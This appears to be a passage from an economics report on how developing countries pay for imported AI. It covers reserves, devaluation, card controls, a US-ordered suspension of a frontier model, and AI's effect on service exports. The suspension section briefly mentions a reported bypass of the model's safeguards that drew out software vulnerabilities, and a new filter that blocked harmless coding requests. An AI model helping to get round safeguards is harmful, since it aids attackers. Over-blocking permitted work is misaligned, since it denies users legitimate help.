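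The two Federal Reserve studies do not contradict each other, because an effect of 0.2 points is small enough to be hidden by the other changes in the table. Di Giovanni also expects higher AI spending in 2026 and 2027 to widen the deficit if other investment recovers.

Rising share prices could also widen the deficit, because people whose shares have gained value tend to save less. In *The Return of Global Imbalances?*, a Brookings Institution paper, Milesi-Ferretti (2026) attributes the wider deficit mainly to strong American demand, weak growth in export markets and higher interest rates. He counts rising investment and asset prices, which the AI boom has fuelled, among the sources of that demand. American private saving fell by nearly 3 percentage points of GDP between 1995 and 2000, during the dot-com boom, but has so far fallen by only half a point during the AI boom, partly because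 the companies doing the investing have kept their own saving high.

AI-related goods made up 23 per cent of American imports in 2025 but had no clear effect on the overall deficit, because other imports and investment moved in the opposite direction. In the middle-income example, the AI import bill is only 0.16 per cent of imports, so its effect would be even harder to detect. The government's budget would be a better guide to that country's current account deficit.

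Building computing capacity affects the current account more than raising productivity does. Fiori and colleagues found that broad productivity advances, which do not require a build-up of equipment, cause no significant change in the current account. A company that buys tokens installs almost nothing, so its country gets something closer to a broad productivity advance. But the country also has to pay the foreign supplier, and the American estimates do not capture that payment.

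A country that builds its own data centres, as the United States does, imports much of the equipment up front. Suppose it spends $500 million on imported servers that last five years, instead of paying $150 million a year for foreign tokens. If everything else comes from local suppliers, its current account is $350 million worse in the year it buys the servers and $150 million better in each of the next four. Over the five years it pays $250 million less abroad, provided that its data centre can do the same work and the price of foreign tokens does not fall.

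## Currency, price and access risks of paying for AI in dollars

Foreign sellers of both servers and tokens usually want dollars. A Chilean company buys them from its bank at the market rate. In a country short of foreign currency, a similar company might wait months for them, pay far more than the official rate, or find that its card no longer works abroad.

### Reserves and import cover

Countries hold foreign exchange reserves to protect themselves against shortages of foreign currency. In a paper on measuring reserves, Sheridan, Kamali and colleagues define them as external assets that a country's monetary authorities control and can readily use to finance payments abroad or influence the exchange rate. Import cover is a country's reserves divided by its average monthly imports.

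Ethiopia's foreign exchange reserves covered 0.5 months of imports in 2022/23 and 0.7 months in 2023/24 (IMF, 2026). By May 2026 they had risen above $5 billion, mainly because of gold and coffee exports (UNDP, 2026). That was enough for more than three months of imports, a common benchmark. The IMF's *Assessing Reserve Adequacy in Low-Income Countries* presents evidence that poorer countries with more than three months of cover kept consumption steadier during external shocks, although countries that build up reserves may also be better run in other ways.

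The invented middle-income country imports $125 billion a year and spends $204 million of that on AI. How heavily the AI bill weighs depends on its reserves:

| Import cover | Reserves | Yearly AI bill as a share of reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $62.5 billion | 0.3 per cent |
| 3 months | $31.3 billion | 0.7 per cent |
| 0.5 months | $5.2 billion | 3.9 per cent |

Export earnings replenish the reserves, so the AI bill alone would not drain them. But when reserves cover half a month of imports, the central bank has to decide which importers get dollars, and buyers of AI services compete with importers of fuel and medicine.

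A country in that position may also be unable to run a larger current account deficit. Mien and Butail (2026), in *Financing for Low-Income Countries*, studied 57 poorer countries and found that access to foreign finance limits the size of their deficits. Only 11 of the 55 with data ran a surplus in 2025. One was Ghana, which had a deficit of 2.3 per cent of GDP in 2022 but moved into surplus after it defaulted and could no longer borrow abroad, helped later by a higher gold price. A country that cannot run a larger deficit must cut other imports to pay for more AI. Its current account balance then stays the same, so a finance ministry that watched only that balance would miss the cost.

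### Thirlwall's formula

The British economist Anthony Thirlwall argued that a shortage of foreign currency can hold back growth for decades. The formula in Thirlwall (1979), in *The balance of payments constraint as an explanation of international growth rate*, follows from three assumptions. A country cannot finance an ever-growing deficit, so in the long run its imports can grow only as fast as its exports. Its imports rise by π per cent when its income rises by 1 per cent, where π is the income elasticity of demand for imports. And the prices of foreign goods relative to domestic ones stay roughly constant. If income grows at rate y, imports grow at π × y. Setting this equal to export growth, x, gives

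y = x ÷ π.

Britain's exports grew by 4.46 per cent a year between 1953 and 1976, and its income elasticity of demand for imports was 1.51, so Thirlwall's formula gives growth of 2.95 per cent a year, against an actual rate of 2.71. For Japan it gives 13.15 per cent, against an actual 8.55. Thirlwall's explanation is that Japan had reached the limit of what it could produce, and so it accumulated surpluses. The constraint sets a maximum growth rate, and a country can grow more slowly.

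Suppose a country's exports grow by 4 per cent a year and its income elasticity of demand for imports is 1.6. Its economy can then grow by 2.5 per cent a year without imports outpacing exports. If AI makes up 0.16 per cent of imports and doubles every year regardless of income, it adds 0.16 points to import growth and lowers that ceiling to 2.4 per cent. If AI makes up 2 per cent of imports and grows by half each year, the ceiling falls to 1.9 per cent. Both results assume that AI replaces no other imports and brings in no exports. Restoring the original rate would take an extra 0.16 points of export growth in the first case and almost a full point in the second.

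Thirlwall warned that raising productive capacity without easing the constraint on demand "will merely lead to unemployment". If he is right, AI that makes banks and shops more efficient does less for a country short of dollars than AI that helps it sell abroad.

Many economists reject the idea that the balance of payments limits growth. In the orthodox view, the exchange rate moves until exports and imports match, and growth depends on labour, capital and technology. Thirlwall (2011), in *Balance of payments constrained growth models*, replies that a government can change its nominal exchange rate more easily than the real one, because rivals may adjust their prices and a devaluation raises prices at home. Even a successful devaluation helps only once, so for devaluation to raise growth permanently, the currency would have to keep falling.

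Others suspect that the formula is true by definition. If an economist calculates π by dividing import growth by income growth, and imports and exports have grown at the same rate, x ÷ π must equal income growth. John McCombie raised this objection in 1981 but later withdrew it. McCombie (2011), in *Criticisms and defences of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model*, points out that researchers estimate π statistically, allowing for prices. They usually find that prices matter little, but the effect should be large if prices did the adjusting. Blecker (2021), in *Thirlwall's law is not a tautology*, accepts the theory but finds that some tests of it come close to an identity with American data, but not with Mexican data. McCombie (2023) disputes this finding in *Why the conventional test of Thirlwall’s law is still not a ‘near-tautology’*.

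McCombie also responds to the argument that foreign demand never limits a small country because it can sell as much as it likes at the world price. He notes that exports respond strongly to world income, which they should not do if this were true. Paul Krugman draws the opposite causal conclusion from the same figures. He argues that countries that grow fast for other reasons develop more products to sell, which gives them favourable elasticities. Thomas Palley objects that nothing in the model makes productive capacity grow in line with demand.

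Krugman's objection is the most damaging to using the formula for policy, because it reverses the formula's cause and effect. But the short-run problem remains, because a country whose coffee crop fails runs out of dollars whether demand or supply limits its growth over thirty years.

### What a devaluation does to the price

In March 2024 Egypt's central bank let the pound fall from about 31 to about 50 per dollar. A Cairo firm that bought the same AI as the Chilean engineering firm, for $12,000 a year, would have seen its cost rise from 372,000 to 600,000 pounds, or by 61 per cent, although no supplier had changed its prices. The effect on the country's import bill depends on how much the firm cuts back:

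| Elasticity of demand | AI bought | Cost in pounds | Dollars paid abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 600,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.5 | 21 per cent less | 472,000 | $9,450 |
| 1 | 38 per cent less | 372,000 | $7,440 |

After the devaluation, the country spends fewer dollars on AI only because its firms use less of it. Suppose a firm uses AI for work that would otherwise cost 450,000 pounds a year in wages. Before the devaluation the AI cost 372,000 pounds, so the firm saved 78,000 by using it. Afterwards the AI costs 600,000 pounds, so the firm would save 150,000 by going back to staff, until wages caught up. A firm that sells its engineering services in dollars avoids this problem because its income in pounds rises along with its costs. Firms that sell only at home bear the exchange risk.

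Falling AI prices can offset a weaker currency, but mainly for buyers who pay by the token, since a subscription that stays at $20 a month does not get cheaper. If token prices fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a 61 per cent rise in the local-currency price would be offset in about ten weeks for a buyer who does not move to each new model.

### Card limits and currency controls

Governments that want to avoid a devaluation often ration dollars, and banks can limit card payments almost overnight. In 2022, Nigerian banks cut the limit for foreign spending on naira cards to $20 a month, and several then stopped these payments altogether. When OpenAI launched its $20 monthly subscription in 2023, one payment would have used up the month's allowance, and any tax would have pushed it over the limit. Nigerians with dollar accounts could still subscribe, and others bought virtual dollar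 cards at exchange rates closer to those on the parallel (unofficial) market. Banks began to reopen naira cards to foreign payments in 2025.

Other governments and banks chose different methods:

| Country | Control | Effect on a buyer of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | From October 2023 banks blocked foreign payments on pound debit cards and limited credit cards, then relaxed the rules after the 2024 devaluation | A customer without a credit card could not subscribe |
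| Argentina | In 2024 the state added charges of 60 per cent to card purchases in dollars, half of it an advance on income tax | A $20 plan cost as much as $32 at the official rate |
| Bangladesh | Central bank rules capped a single online card purchase at $300 | A subscription fitted under the cap, but an $800 monthly token bill did not |
| Ethiopia | Until the birr floated in July 2024, companies queued for dollars at the official rate | A firm had to wait or pay the parallel rate |

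Ethiopia still had a gap between its official and parallel rates in May 2026, although UNDP describes it as stable.

Argentina's approach raised the price for everyone, though some buyers could later reclaim the tax advance. A cap like Nigeria's hurts small firms and households most, because large exporters usually have their own dollars. The number of AI subscriptions these controls prevented is unknown, because balance of payments data do not include declined card payments. A small AI import bill can therefore mean either that people do not want AI or that they cannot get dollars to pay for it.

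Suppliers have made the most effort to lower prices and ease payment in large markets. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees (under $5) a month, payable through India's instant payment system. In November it offered new Indian users a free year. Google gave millions of customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 months of its paid AI plan. When OpenAI extended Go to 16 more Asian countries that October, customers in Pakistan could pay in local currency, but those in Bangladesh had to pay in dollars.

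Billing in local currency removes the customer's need for a card that can pay in dollars, and it delays the effect of a devaluation until the supplier changes its price. The country still needs dollars when the supplier converts its earnings. Foreign airlines sell tickets in Nigeria for naira, and in mid-2023 they held more than $800 million worth that they could not exchange. An AI company with a similar balance would in effect be lending to Nigeria, and would have good reason to stop accepting naira. A free plan needs no dollars, but users who come to rely on it may start paying once the offer ends.

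### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A buyer with plenty of dollars can still lose access if the supplier's government intervenes. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. That Friday, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

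The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker, generally available models could find the same flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Its new filter stopped the reported technique but also blocked harmless requests in routine coding more often.

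Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the order also went beyond earlier legal practice, which had generally not treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export. Customers usually had no claim under their contracts. Companies' plans for a supplier's failure did not help much either, because they had not allowed for a working service that the law barred the supplier from providing.

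This episode did limited damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms can have come to depend on it, although Woodward and Rogoyski report that some had already built it into their work and had to stop mid-task. Anthropic's older models and its rivals' products remained available. But switching to another American developer does not remove the risk, because the same government can issue the same order. Washington also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

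Soon after the shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In India, Anthropic's second-largest market, the debate led to proposals for a public AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and calls to adopt open and Chinese models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). That sum is more than a fifth of what all foreign customers would pay Anthropic in a year at its third-quarter rate. This is a high price for insurance against a nineteen-day interruption, but it would look more reasonable if the next one lasted longer or covered more models.

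The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also expects some countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China controls technology exports too and could restrict its companies' future models. They compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and its European allies built their own system, Galileo, despite decades of good relations with Washington.

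### AI and fuel

A country that loses its AI supplier, like one that loses its fuel supplier, struggles to find a replacement quickly. A fuel importer needs another cargo and a ship to carry it, while an AI customer needs a new contract, permission to send its data to another company, and time to check that its programs still work with a different model.

Fuel matters far more than AI at present. An IMF team said that Ethiopia had temporary fuel shortages and sharp increases in the price of imported fuel and fertiliser when war in the Middle East disrupted trade in 2026 (Capital Ethiopia, 2026). A fuel shortage stops lorries and irrigation pumps within days. Most firms that lost access to AI today would work more slowly, but one that had let its drafting staff go might be unable to finish a tender.

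Countries can also store fuel. International Energy Agency members that are net oil importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Customers cannot stockpile tokens this way, and their prepaid credit is useless while the law forbids the supplier to serve them.

Running an open-weight model on its own machine is the closest a company can come to stockpiling AI as it would fuel. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model, and unlike diesel, the model is not used up. The company needs dollars to buy the machine, but a shortage of foreign currency cannot then interrupt the service until the hardware needs replacing.

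The largest open models are hard to run this way. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 2.8 terabytes of fast memory at one byte per parameter, far more than an office computer has. It was also weaker than the closed models in the cyber tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. On a simulated company network of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The Chilean engineering firm could manage with a much smaller model for its tender documents if it had tested the program on that model beforehand.

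## Service exports that AI can replace

A country can also lose export income when its foreign customers adopt AI. Suppose an American retailer ends its contract with a contact centre in Manila and answers its customers with an American developer's chatbot. The retailer now pays another US resident instead of a Philippine one. Philippine service exports fall and the current account worsens, but the Philippines' spending on AI imports does not change.

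For a country that exports many services, such losses could easily exceed the cost of the AI it imports. The invented middle-income country's AI bill was 0.04 per cent of GDP. India's services exports are worth about 10 per cent of GDP, so a fall of only 0.4 per cent in them would also cost 0.04 per cent of GDP.

Clients may buy less work from service exporters or pay less for the same work, but exporters that use AI themselves may win new business.

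### One support contract before and after AI

Suppose the Manila contact centre answers 1.2 million queries a year for the retailer at $2 each. Its 100 agents handle 12,000 queries apiece, and it earns $2.4 million, or $24,000 per agent. That is close to the industry average of about $21,000 per worker. Philippine outsourcing companies had revenue of $40 billion and about 1.9 million workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

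The table shows how AI could affect the contract. If the centre uses AI itself, it pays a foreign supplier 10 cents a query and its agents work 15 per cent faster, the gain found in a 2025 study of customer support.

| Case | Queries | Price | Receipts | Paid abroad for AI | Net receipts | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.2 million | $2.00 | $2.40 million | $0 | $2.40 million | 100 |
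| The retailer's chatbot takes half the queries | 0.6 million | $2.00 | $1.20 million | $0 | $1.20 million | 50 |
| The retailer negotiates a lower price | 1.2 million | $1.50 | $1.80 million | $0.12 million | $1.68 million | 87 |
| The centre cuts its price and wins a second client | 2.0 million | $1.50 | $3.00 million | $0.20 million | $2.80 million | 145 |

At the lower price, the centre must answer 43 per cent more queries to bring in as much foreign currency as before. Refusing to buy AI might not protect the centre, because a rival that buys it could offer the retailer $1.50.

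Real contracts mix these cases. A chatbot tends to take the easy queries, so the centre might charge $2.80 for each of the 600,000 harder ones that remain. Its average price would then rise by 40 per cent, but its receipts would fall by 30 per cent. A rising average price is therefore poor evidence that an exporter's receipts are safe.

### What India and the Philippines have at stake

India buys far more goods than it sells and covers most of the gap with services and money that Indians abroad send home. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Reserve Bank of India's release of 1 December, as reported in IANS's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026). The line for other transfers is the remainder.

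| Item | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | −89.0 | −88.6 |
| Services | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| Primary income | −17.0 | −21.7 |
| Money received from Indians abroad | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| Other transfers | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Current account | −18.8 | −19.2 |

India's services surplus grew by 5.9 per cent, and exports of computer services and other business services both rose. The current account deficit widened slightly because India paid more interest and profit to foreign investors, but it shrank from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent of GDP.

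If India's services exports had been a tenth lower, the deficit would have been about 3 per cent of GDP instead of 2, before anything else adjusted. That would be a serious change, but the goods balance can move further in a year. The goods deficit rose from 6.83 per cent of GDP in April–June 2025 to 9.47 per cent in April–June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). India also has large foreign exchange reserves, which cover more than 11 months of imports, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags Risks of India’s Reliance on Foreign AI Platforms*.

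Growth in India's services exports slowed from an average of 14 per cent a year in the three years to March 2025 to 8 per cent in April–November 2025, according to Informist's *Services exports critical buffer amid global uncertainty*. Outlook Business gives 6.5 per cent for April–December. The two figures probably rest on different data, since both could be right only if exports in December fell by more than 5 per cent from a year earlier. The government's annual Economic Survey attributes the slowdown to tougher competition and uncertainty about policy. AI may be part of that competition, but the dollar totals cannot show whether it is, because they combine price and quantity.

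The Philippines exports fewer digitally delivered services than India, but its current account is more vulnerable to losing them. 五味 puts these exports at 5 per cent of GDP in 2025 for the Philippines and 8 per cent for India. In both countries, about nine-tenths of them are computer services and other business services, the kinds of work that AI does best. The Philippines ran a current account deficit of nearly 4 per cent of GDP in 2024, and the deficit would have been more than twice as large without its digital exports.

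Philippine contact centres also depend heavily on the United States, where about 75 per cent of their clients are based, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, including a bill in Congress, could therefore cut exports even if AI did not. The Straits Times notes that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any such rule takes effect, and this delay would be easy to mistake for an effect of automation.

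The industry's association still forecasts growth, with revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028, according to Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*. That is an increase of 2.7 to 8.1 per cent a year from $40 billion in 2025. The lower rate might not keep up with inflation.

### Call centre jobs: a global fall and a Philippine rise

In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarter-end headcounts since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries, coincided with the spread of AI chatbots and was steepest in the most recent quarter.

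Philippine contact centres and related business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4 per cent, and employed 1.68 million in total.

Call centre employment can fall worldwide while growing in one country. If there were 10 million call centre workers at the peak, a 5.3 per cent fall would remove 530,000 jobs. If the Philippines added 60,000 jobs over the same period, other countries would have lost a combined 590,000. Companies can cut costs by automating some of their support and moving the rest from Ohio to Manila. This adds jobs in the Philippines while removing them elsewhere, at least until the companies automate the work in Manila too.

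The two counts also differ in scope, source and period. The Philippine figure covers a whole industry segment, including back-office work as well as telephone support, and comes from an association with an interest in reporting good news. It stops at the end of 2025, whereas Revelio Labs' series runs into 2026. Revelio Labs finds that call centre employment in middle-income countries as a group has stalled or declined since ChatGPT appeared, while other office work there has kept growing. The Philippines may be an exception, or its call centres may be doing less well than the wider industry.

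Growth in total employment also does not rule out job losses to AI, since hiring might have been faster without it. The industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, which required growth of 9.6 per cent a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4 per cent a year. The Straits Times partly attributes the cut to an overambitious original target, which seems fair given that employment grew by only 3.7 per cent in 2025.

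Export receipts matter more to the current account than jobs do, and the two may no longer move together as closely. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes export revenue that keeps rising while job growth slows. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, from India's Economic Survey, looked for a similar change in the United States, using monthly data from March 2016 to July 2025. After December 2022, employment in professional, business and information services responded less to output growth than before, while the rest of the private sector showed no such change. The Survey notes that this shift coincided with generative AI but does not treat it as proof that AI was the cause.

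Interviews in the exporting countries suggest the same. For the World Bank study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) spoke to representatives of 40 firms that export digital services from the Philippines and Uzbekistan. The representatives described job losses as still modest and mostly among junior and lower-skilled staff. Managers have reason to play down such losses, and the interviews took place before the strongest current models existed. Bjurman Bergman and Wang also found that large and multinational firms were gaining at the expense of smaller local ones, so a larger share of the industry's profits may go abroad.

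### What causal studies have found

The most direct evidence on AI and trade in services comes from an online marketplace where companies hire freelancers, mostly in other countries. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) uses the marketplace's records from January 2022 to December 2024, which cover more than 2,700 skills. Clients are concentrated in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and many workers are in South Asia.

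They first scored each skill's exposure to AI. They asked a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the skill's tasks with little human help, then averaged the answers. On a scale of 0 to 10, English translation scored about 9.2, writing 9.05, asbestos removal 2.5 and fashion modelling 1.9.

They then compared what happened to more exposed and less exposed skills before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between skills and any change that affected all skills in the same week. For contracts going to developing countries, the result was

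change in contracts = e^(−0.608 × exposure) − 1,

with exposure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At the average exposure of 0.65, contracts were about a third lower than they would have been at zero exposure. Betai and Chen found no such effect for workers in developed countries.

The value of the work fell by more than the number of contracts. The slides put the fall in value at 43 per cent in the summary and 53 per cent beside the main table. The summary figure is the better one, because the table's coefficient of −0.820 converts to a fall of about 41 per cent. The 53 per cent figure seems to be the coefficient times exposure, read directly as a percentage.

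Freelancers who stayed won 37 per cent fewer jobs each but earned 41 per cent more per job, so their total earnings did not change significantly. Those who left, about a third of the active workers at average exposure, bore most of the loss. The best-paid 1 per cent of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

These estimates do not directly imply that India's service exports will fall by a third or more. Few skills have an exposure near zero, so the comparison between average and zero exposure is partly an extrapolation. A skill that scores 9 lost about 31 per cent of its contracts relative to one that scores 3. If clients moved money from translation to less exposed work, the method would also count the shift as a loss without counting the matching gain. Clients can also drop a freelancer overnight, but a bank with a five-year contract for an Indian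 company to run its computer systems cannot leave that quickly. On the other hand, the data end in 2024, and models have since become much better at the work these freelancers sell.

Experiments inside companies have measured productivity gains that could help exporters compete. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Agents with access to an AI assistant served customers faster and earned higher ratings. Customers came back for more help about as often as before, so working faster does not seem to have reduced quality. The experiment did not study whether foreign clients respond to such gains by offering more work or by demanding lower prices.

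AI can also make it easier to sell across languages. An early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, according to Fortune. That figure is for goods, but a customer service agent in Manila could use a similar tool to serve customers in German. Competitors in other countries can use these tools too. IMA India expects AI to make workers in emerging economies more competitive but also to weaken the advantage that India gets from its English speakers.

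Studies of whole countries offer weaker evidence. Habib and Kadir's *AI Readiness and Exports of Digitally Deliverable Services* uses data on 151 countries from 2010 to 2022, almost all of it from before ChatGPT. Countries that are ready for AI also differ from others in many other ways that help exports. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead use a trade model in *AI Meets Trade* and conclude that a country needs strong AI adoption at home to stay competitive in the sectors most exposed to it.

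### India's "slow pincer movement"

*AI’s hidden cost for India*, a 2026 article by a physicist in The Pioneer, describes a "slow pincer movement" on the current account, in which imports of AI services rise while the unit value of services exports falls. India has long paid for imported goods by exporting skilled work. AI platforms now bundle in code review, customer support and compliance work and charge by the token, which gives Indian suppliers less power over their prices. On this view, India could train millions of people to use AI and still see its services surplus shrink, because the profit would go to the owners of the models.

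The Economic Survey raises a similar concern more cautiously. It says that firms that once sent most of their computer work to India "may no longer need to do so", and that India's selling point could erode if its companies adapt too slowly.

The argument is right about the direction of the effect on imports, but the amounts are still small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would receive about $22.6 billion a year from all its foreign customers. If India, Anthropic's second-largest market, paid a fifth of that and spent the same amount on other suppliers, its bill would be about $9 billion a year, or 4 per cent of a services surplus that is running at about $216 billion. Both assumptions probably overstate the bill. But if the bill grew 13-fold in a year, as Anthropic's revenue recently did, it would offset more than half of the surplus.

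India's services surplus already subtracts imports of AI services, and it still grew by $3 billion between the two July–September quarters. It excludes the profits of any Indian subsidiaries of AI developers, which count as primary income. India's net primary income payments rose by $4.7 billion, but they cover interest and profits on all foreign investment, and the totals don't separate out AI's share.

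The claim about exports is harder to test because it concerns prices, and the official totals show only values. Receipts could be growing more slowly because prices are falling or because clients are putting off new projects. The freelance data give the claim some support. The value of contracts fell by more than their number, so the average contract across the market became about 13 per cent cheaper at average exposure, even though the workers who stayed earned more for each job. This fall in unit value is consistent with the argument, and it occurred in a part of the market where clients can switch quickly. India's large outsourcing companies may see a similar fall later, when their long contracts come up for renewal.

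Adding the two losses together is the weakest step in the argument, because exporters also buy AI to defend their sales. In the Manila example, the centre spent 10 cents of every $1.50 on foreign AI. If every Indian services exporter did the same, AI would cost them about 0.7 per cent of India's GDP, many times the bill of the hypothetical middle-income country. Their receipts would have to rise by about 7 per cent to cover it, which is roughly what they gained in 2025. With that increase, the bill would be worth paying despite its size, provided that clients did not use the same technology to demand a price cut.

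## How much of the spending stays in the country

When the Manila contact centre pays a foreign supplier 10 cents a query for AI, none of the 10 cents stays in the Philippines. Some of it would if the centre bought from a Philippine company, or if the supplier ran its models in a data centre outside Manila. Domestic value capture, the share that becomes local income, is calculated as follows:

domestic value capture = (spending − imported inputs − income due to foreign owners) ÷ spending

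Suppose a customer pays a local supplier 100. If the supplier spends 50 on foreign tokens and owes 10 in profit to a foreign parent, domestic value capture is 40 per cent.

A country's trade balance can improve without any more of the spending staying in the country, for example if the foreign supplier starts billing through a local subsidiary and sends its earnings home as profit.

Revenue that companies book in a country is also a poor guide to how much of the spending stays there. Foreign-owned companies in Ireland exported €262 billion of computer services in 2024, according to KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a study for the Irish government. Building and running all the country's data centres added €2.23 billion to the economy that year, less than 1 per cent of that amount. Ireland keeps more than €2.23 billion because the foreign-owned companies also employ people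 outside data centres, but much of the €262 billion leaves again as licence fees and profits.

A country can gain from using AI even if none of its spending on AI stays in the country. If AI helps the Manila agents answer 15 per cent more queries, the Philippines can benefit even though the whole 10 cents goes abroad.

### What a data centre adds to GDP

GDP is essentially the sum of value added across an economy, and a company's value added is its revenue minus the cost of the inputs it buys. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives figures for one server rack, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's AI chips, in a modern American data centre.

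| Item | Dollars per rack |
|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.0 million |
| Land and building | 0.36 million |
| Power and cooling systems | 0.91 million |
| Other construction costs | 0.24 million |
| Total cost to build | 4.5 million |
| Electricity, per year | 105,000 |
| Maintenance, network and other costs, per year | 85,000 |
| Rent that cloud companies charge, per year | 6.6 to 10.1 million |

At the lowest rent, the rack's value added is about $6.4 million a year, or 97 per cent of its revenue. GDP is measured before depreciation, so the $4.5 million cost of building the facility does not reduce this figure.

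When a local data centre takes over computing that a country used to import, the country's GDP rises by roughly $6.4 million a rack. A rack needs very few staff, so nearly all of this value added is profit for its owner. If the owner is foreign, residents' income rises by far less than GDP. American companies own most of the data centres that Carpinelli and colleagues describe.

During construction, GDP also rises by less than the amount spent, because the equipment is imported. Carpinelli and colleagues find that investment in technology added more than one percentage point to annualised American growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. Most other countries also import the chips, and they do not own the data centres.

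### Four ways to spend 100

The share of AI spending that stays in a country can range from almost none to almost all, depending on who supplies the service and at what price. The estimates below ignore taxes on sales and profits.

If a customer buys directly from a foreign developer, none of the spending stays in the country, but if they buy through a local reseller, the reseller's margin does. The table puts this margin at 16 per cent, which is about the share of customer payments that cloud companies selling Anthropic's models kept in 2025. The split of the margin between wages and profit is a guess.

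A local application firm builds its own product, such as a program that drafts tenders for construction companies, on a foreign model. This example assumes that, of every 100 in revenue, the firm spends 30 on tokens, 10 on foreign cloud services and software, and 45 on local wages, and keeps 15 as profit.

The estimate for a data centre in the country uses the rack above at the lowest rent, $6.6 million a year, and spreads the $4.5 million cost over five years. It also depends on how much of each cost is spent locally. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, estimates that about 30 per cent of the value added from building a data centre stays in Malaysia, as does about 70 per cent of the value added from running one.

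| Arrangement | Local wages and suppliers | Local energy | Local profit | Imported chips and equipment | Foreign services | Profit sent abroad | Total that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service bought directly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Local reseller | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 84 | 0 | 16 |
| Local application firm | 45 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Foreign-owned data centre | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 84 | 6 |
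| Open-weight model on domestically owned servers | 4 | 2 | 84 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Either kind of data centre, if prices only cover costs | 27 | 10 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 37 |

Only 6 of every 100 spent at a foreign-owned data centre stay in the country because rents are far above costs. AMRO's 70 per cent is a share of running costs, which are less than 3 per cent of revenue in this example. If the foreign owner reported its full profit in the host country, the tax on it could exceed local wages and energy bills combined.

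The 84 of profit in these rows is an upper limit. Carpinelli and colleagues took the rents from cloud companies' websites in October 2025, and large customers negotiate discounts. The estimate also leaves out idle time, interest on loans and the cost of the software that manages the machines. If the customer pays for a foreign developer's model, that part of the price also leaves the country.

A domestic owner is unlikely to keep 84 of every 100 either. Anyone can download the same open-weight model, so several local companies could offer it and undercut one another until prices barely covered costs. The country would then keep 37 whether the owner was domestic or foreign, because there would be no profit to send abroad. Customers would benefit most, since the rack would rent for $1.1 million a year, a sixth of the list price.

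Ownership of the data centre matters most when computing power is scarce and expensive. When it is cheap, the largest outflow is the cost of imported chips, whoever owns the data centre. Some of the spending on electricity can also go abroad if the power station burns imported gas.

### What Ireland and Malaysia keep

KPMG's estimate for Ireland is the most detailed official one. It includes the activity of the data centres and their suppliers, as well as what workers at both spend in shops and restaurants.

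| Ireland, 2024 | Construction | Running the data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | €1.0 billion | €1.23 billion |
| Of which the data centres or builders themselves | 57 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Jobs | 11,155 | 8,316 |
| Of which the data centres or builders themselves | 54 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Taxes on employment | €131 million | €149 million |

The total of €2.23 billion is about 0.4 per cent of Ireland's value added. The construction part is temporary. Value added peaked at €3.2 billion in 2020, and KPMG projects that construction jobs will fall to zero by 2030 if no new data centres obtain grid connections.

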